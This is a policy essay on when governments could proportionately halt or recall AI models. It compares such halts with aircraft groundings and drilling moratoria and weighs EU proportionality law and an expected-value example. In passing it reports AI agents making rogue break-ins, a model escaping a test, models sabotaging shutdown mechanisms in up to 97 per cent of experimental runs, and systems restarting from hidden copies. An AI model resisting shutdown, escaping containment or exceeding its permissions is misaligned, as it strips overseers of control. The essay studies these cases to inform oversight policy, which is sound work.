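A grounding suits AI models better than aircraft in one respect, because every copy of a model has exactly the same parameters, whereas two aircraft of the same type differ in age, wear and maintenance. If a model is reckless because of its training, all its copies have that fault. But users' instructions, the tools they connect and the developer's safeguards can make one copy much more dangerous than another. An investigator would therefore have to find out whether the damage came from the model's training or from how that copy was set up. A provider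 could correct a bad setting in a day, but correcting the training might take months.

Models from different companies are more like the rigs in the Gulf. They have no type certificate, and no public register lists what they have in common. They may share methods, training data and habits, as the rigs shared contractors and equipment, but someone has to show that they do. Anthropic's tests of eight other models after the Fable 5 order were a crude version of the inspections that followed the DC-10 crash. To ground models the way the FAA grounds aircraft, a regulator would need an existing register of how each model was trained and which models it was built on. It would also need a test for the suspected fault that it could run on every candidate within days.

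The groundings worked partly because an airliner is easy to find and cannot copy itself. A hosted model is even easier to stop, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model would keep running.

Regulators would also find it harder to decide when to let a model return. Boeing's engineers could trace the fault from a sensor through the software to the tail, then show that the new software stopped it. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's recklessness but found no definitive one. Without a known cause, a regulator would have to rely on repeated tests. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 test runs, so showing that a repaired model did better would take roughly 70,000 clean runs. That many tests would be practical for software,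 though not for aircraft, but they would prove little if the model behaved differently outside them.

The regulator would also have less time. Boeing was still selling essentially the same aircraft when the 20-month MAX grounding ended. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 in about three months, and Anthropic released successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within four. A 20-month halt could end with officials approving an obsolete model while its successors had the same fault. The restriction would therefore have to apply to the fault, so that each new model had to pass the same test before release.

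Stopping can also do harm. Perez compares some halts to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set sequence because an abrupt stop can release heat, pressure or gas. An AI agent stopped in the middle of moving money or repairing a server may leave the work in a dangerous state. The 737 MAX order let aircraft finish their flights, and the drilling moratorium let BP continue its relief wells. An order to halt AI models would need similar exceptions, and officials would have to write them before the emergency.

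The most important difference between these halts and a moratorium on AI models may be the size of the class. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, passengers could fly on other aircraft. A moratorium on every frontier model would be closer to grounding all airliners. The United States did that on 11 September 2001, when hijackers were using aircraft as weapons and nobody knew how many more attacks were coming. It let airlines start flying again two days later, with tighter security, long before investigators had finished.

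## How the cases compare on whether a halt is proportionate

Grounding every airliner in September 2001 disrupted far more people than the drilling moratorium did, but it is much easier to defend. This suggests that the size of a halt is a poor guide to whether a government should order it. Proportionality, the test European courts use, is a better guide.

### A legal test in three steps

German courts developed the test, and a 1958 judgment about pharmacies gave it a fixed structure. The jurist Fritz Fleiner had earlier put the idea more vividly: the police should not shoot sparrows with cannons. EU law took the test over, and the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) applied it to a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. *Principle of Proportionality* names the three steps as suitability, necessity and proportionality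 in the strict sense. A judge asks:

1. Can the measure achieve a legitimate aim?
2. If several measures could achieve it, is this the least burdensome?
3. Are the disadvantages in proportion to the aim?

A measure has to pass all three steps. The first two roughly match the last two premises of the argument for a moratorium, that a halt would reduce the risk and that nothing milder would do nearly as well. The argument has no premise that matches the third. All five premises could be true and the moratorium could still be wrong, because a halt could be the only measure that works and still do more harm than it prevents.

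According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually strike down the EU's own acts only if these are manifestly disproportionate, but they normally expect a member state to have chosen the least restrictive means. An EU-wide halt would therefore be easier to defend in court than the same halt by one country. In the hormone case, the court upheld the ban even though the science was disputed and some firms stood to lose a lot of money. *Personal Immigration*, a law firm's page on EU case law, explains that even under the stricter standard, a state need not rule out hypothetical alternatives. A government defending a halt would only have to address realistic ones, such as a better filter.

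American regulators face no general test of this kind. Judge Feldman came close to applying the second step when he objected that the government had not considered suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules. The Kill Switch Act's proportionality clause is also less than the full test, because it concerns only the incident.

### When the harm may be irreversible

A precautionary approach lets officials act on weaker evidence when waiting could cause permanent harm. In March 1996 the EU banned exports of British beef, a week after the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. Nobody knew how many people would fall ill. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, accepting that the authorities did not have to wait until the danger was fully clear.

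Precaution changes each step of the test. At the first step, officials can rely on a plausible account of how the harm would happen instead of proof. At the second, they may choose a harsher measure if the milder one works as well on average but leaves a larger chance of permanent loss. At the third, they give extra weight to permanent harm, such as the leak of military plans. But the test still applies. EU courts have refused to let a purely hypothetical risk justify a ban, and under EU guidance officials should review precautionary measures as evidence comes in.

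American courts require more evidence of harm before they issue an order themselves. Perez cites a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was too lenient a standard for a preliminary injunction. Under that ruling, someone asking a court to halt a class of AI models would need evidence that irreparable harm was likely.

Precaution also counts against a halt if the halt could do permanent harm, for example to patients whose hospital relies on a model. Some harm is permanent only because of how people set up their systems. Perez suggests holding certain transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable, so that someone can step in after an agent has acted. Exchanges did something similar when they cancelled trades after the Flash Crash. The more damage people can undo, the weaker the precautionary case for a moratorium.

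### The cases side by side

| Case | Harm that occurred | Harm feared | Rogue action or misuse | Shared cause | Recallable | Measure taken or proposed | Test for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None reported | Failure of a payment system | Misuse | Yes, a skill that rivals soon matched | Yes | No general release | None stated |
| AI trading agents | None outside simulations | Sudden market crash | Mostly neither | Yes for false news, less so for falling prices | Hosted models only | Freezes and limits on orders | Controls in place at each broker |
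| OpenAI's agents | Break-ins, little lasting damage | A swarm that hijacks the internet | Rogue | Partly: recklessness, but perhaps not swarming | Yes | OpenAI's own pauses | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Claude Fable 5 | None shown | Expert hacking by anyone | Misuse | Yes for the reported exploit | Yes | 18-day suspension | None at first, later a new filter and promises |
| Kimi K3 | Escape from a test | Hacking that nobody can monitor | Both | Yes | No | Trade, hosting and purchasing limits | None |
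| AI Kill Switch Act | Break-in at Hugging Face | Deaths, large losses, loss of control | Rogue | Not considered | Hosted models only | Orders to one company at a time | None |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | The same break-in | Loss of human control | Mostly rogue | Assumed | In part | Pause on advanced development | New agency has rules and reviews in place |
| DC-10, 1979 | 273 deaths | More crashes | Neither | Maintenance at two airlines, plus weak design | Yes | 37-day grounding | Inspections and a better stall warning |
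| 737 MAX, 2019 | 346 deaths | More crashes | Neither | Yes, one software function | Yes | 20-month grounding | New software, training and checks |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 11 deaths and a huge spill | Another blowout | Neither | Suspected, later supported | Yes | Halt of four and a half months | New safety rules and a way to contain a blowout |
| Short selling, 2008 | Collapsing bank shares | Runs on banks | Neither | No defect identified | Yes | Ban for 14 trading days | None, a date tied to the bank rescue |

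In the older cases, people had died or banks were in trouble before anyone ordered a halt. In the AI cases, there was little or no damage, so the argument for a halt depends almost entirely on what might happen next. The Binance theft cost far more than any of the AI cases, but AI contributed only one step to it.

The 737 MAX grounding passes the test most clearly. The harm was severe, investigators confirmed a shared cause, regulators could reach every aircraft, and a milder measure, a procedure for pilots, had already failed to prevent a second crash. None of the AI cases has all of these features. A ban on Kimi K3 fails the first step for copies that people already have. On the public evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 fails the second step, because the government never ordered anything milder. A halt on the models behind trading agents would also fail the second step, because freezing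 the agents' orders would work faster and leave the models available for other uses. The hold on Mythos Preview does much better, because defenders kept their access and hardly anyone else lost anything, as the public had never had the model.

The restart conditions in the table may matter as much as the decision to stop. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents, and let the aircraft fly again once operators had modified the battery system. Perez points out that neither this order nor the 737 MAX order set a return date or waited for the accident investigation to finish. Both fleets returned to service on proof that the danger was gone. An order of that kind should last about as long as the danger does, which makes it easier to justify at the second step than a fixed six-month halt.

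### A ladder of responses

Someone who thinks a moratorium too harsh has plenty of alternatives. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sorted what a developer can do to a hosted model into limits on users, frequency, capabilities and uses, with shutdown at the far end. With halts that cover several companies added, a ladder from narrow to broad has six steps:

1. Block accounts. The provider needs records that connect particular users to the harm. This suits misuse by a few people, but a rogue model may do the same thing for the next customer.
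2. Disable one capability, such as placing trades or running code. Investigators have to show that the harm depends on it. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.
3. Throttle the model, meaning limit how much it can do in an hour. The evidence needed is that the harm grows with speed or volume, as it would with a swarm of agents. A throttle does little if a single answer could help someone make a weapon.
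4. Suspend one model. The evidence should point to a fault in the model itself that the measures above can't contain. It should also show that users can't simply get the same danger from a rival.
5. Halt every model with the same flaw. Testers have to reproduce the flaw in each model they want to stop, and a model that passes stays on sale.
6. Halt the whole class. Officials need good reason to think that the flaw is common, that no test could pick out the affected models in time, and that the order would reach most of them.

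The draft severity score for jailbreaks can help with the fourth step but not with the sixth.

Governments need not start with the mildest measure. If damage is spreading by the hour, a government could suspend a model for two days and then ease the restrictions as investigators learn more. O'Brien and colleagues also show how to reduce the harm a broad measure does. In their hypothetical scenario, agents running on a popular model mount a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the developer cuts the number of requests allowed per hour. Emergency services and energy companies keep full access because the developer had already listed them as exempt. Without that list, the developer would have had to either harm these users or let the agents continue.

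A rogue model might also resist being stopped. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. In more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown only about 16 per cent of the time. Either figure would be alarming if stopping a model depended on its cooperation, but a model can act only through the ordinary software that runs it. An engineer can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connections whatever the model produces. At every step of the ladder, the person ordering the stop should rely on controls outside the model and never on an instruction to it.

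### A scheme that matches responses to severity

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers the most developed scheme for matching a response to the severity of an incident. It has three classes:

- Class 0 calls for local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.
- Class 1 justifies real restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
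- Class 2 justifies shutting down power and industrial production, which could endanger billions of people, to prevent something worse.

Within each class, the response also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is not, as in a flash crash, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. When the AI is working against them, people should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a contained system could restart from hidden copies.

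On this scale, all the AI incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, would be Class 0 at most. A moratorium on comparable models would be closest to a Class 1 circuit breaker, which lets a regulator order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across sectors. The scheme includes more drastic responses than a moratorium. It also explains why a restart test that suits a faulty trading agent could be dangerously weak for a model that hides.

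The scheme is partly circular as a guide to proportionality, though. It defines Class 1 as an incident severe enough to merit restrictions on infrastructure, and then prescribes those restrictions. So it gives an official little help in judging whether a particular attack is that severe.

A scheme based on damage has a different weakness, which is how it handles near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a set of criteria on ten incidents and found that they worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes. But a flaw in a platform for AI agents rated only 2 or 3 for the harm it did, although it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. The Hugging Face attack was a similar near miss. Officials who count only the damage done will do too little after such incidents, but almost any incident could justify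 a halt if they count everything that might have happened.

### A worked example with invented figures

The third step of the test requires some way of weighing benefits against harms. The figures in this example are invented. A government is choosing between halting a class of models and a milder measure, such as disabling one capability. The net benefit of either in a month is

net benefit = p × L × r − c,

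where p is the chance of a disaster that month, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and c is what the measure costs.

| | Share of risk removed | Cost per month | Net benefit: 1% chance of a $50 billion loss | Net benefit: 10% chance of a $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 60% | $2 billion | −$1.7 billion | +$28 billion |
| Milder measure | 50% | $0.2 billion | +$0.05 billion | +$24.8 billion |

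In the first case, the expected loss, p × L, is $0.5 billion a month. The halt saves 60 per cent of that, or $0.3 billion, but costs $2 billion. The milder measure saves $0.25 billion and costs $0.2 billion, so it saves slightly more than it costs. In the second case, the expected loss is $50 billion a month. The halt saves ten percentage points more of that loss than the milder measure does, or $5 billion, and costs only $1.8 billion more.

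With these costs and effects, neither measure is worthwhile if the expected loss is below $0.4 billion a month. The milder measure is better between $0.4 billion and $18 billion, and the halt is better above that. For a $50 billion disaster, the halt is better only if the monthly chance exceeds 36 per cent. A small change in effectiveness can also reverse the result. The milder measure would be better than the halt if it removed 57 per cent of the larger risk instead of 50.

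Nobody knows the expected loss to within a factor of ten. The survey that Semafor reported, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is one of the few sources of numbers. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe between June 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 0.25 per cent a month if spread evenly. But the survey's highest category of financial loss runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. At $100 billion, the expected loss is $0.25 billion a month, and neither measure is worth its cost. At $1 trillion, it is $2.5 billion a month, and the milder measure is the best choice. At $10 trillion, it is $25 billion a month, and the halt is the best choice. The same answer from the experts is therefore compatible with all three policies. Most of the survey's categories also do not concern rogue models.

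Evidence on effectiveness is no better. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from three public databases and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. They did not try to determine whether any response had worked, or even whether the organisation had carried it out. The cases compared here suggest that r could be close to zero for a halt that leaves equally capable rivals on sale, as in June, and fairly high for one that stops a single faulty model.

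Costs are a little easier to estimate, though only roughly. Boeing's own estimate of its losses from the 737 MAX grounding works out at about $0.9 billion a month, for one manufacturer and one type of aircraft. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the suspension of Fable 5, and a halt on every frontier model would affect many more businesses.

The sum also treats each month separately. If nobody repairs the fault during the halt, the danger returns when the halt ends, and the government has spent $2 billion a month to postpone it. But a short halt can be worth more than calculated if investigators use it to find the cause, because later decisions will then be based on better figures.

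### Costs that the sum leaves out

Losing defenders' tools would lower r in the example. If that cut the halt's effect from 60 per cent to below about 54, the milder measure would be the better choice even for the $500 billion disaster.

Other services may fail when a model they depend on becomes unavailable. A railway accident shows how a sensible shutdown can cause a disaster. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and, following the railway's instructions, left the engine off. The engine had been supplying the train's air brakes. The train, which was carrying crude oil, rolled seven miles downhill into Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez, who discusses the accident, found no law that requires hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to keep essential services going without AI. He proposes a duty to maintain a minimum, such as enough capacity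 to triage patients or authorise payments. Such a duty would make a future halt less harmful and so easier to justify.

A company that expects a halt also has a reason to hide incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues treat public denial as a response that can prolong harm, because it delays information that regulators need. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Moran in the U.S. Congress, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Companies might be more candid with the Commerce Department than with Homeland Security, which would hold the shutdown power under the Kill Switch Act. But the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June, so developers may still worry that reporting an incident could lead to a halt.

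Some of the harms at stake are hard to measure in money. The expert survey's severity scale has separate columns for deaths, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, and its top class includes a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. Even a scale this broad can miss harms. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* found that psychological distress and emotional dependence on a chatbot did not fit the existing descriptions of severity. A halt can also do harm that is hard to price. The power to order one gives an administration leverage over its critics, and estimates of lost revenue may leave out the harm to someone who loses a model they rely on for medical advice. Officials should list such harms from both the halt and the disaster alongside the monetary estimates, because inventing a price for them would hide how much of the decision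 is a political judgement.
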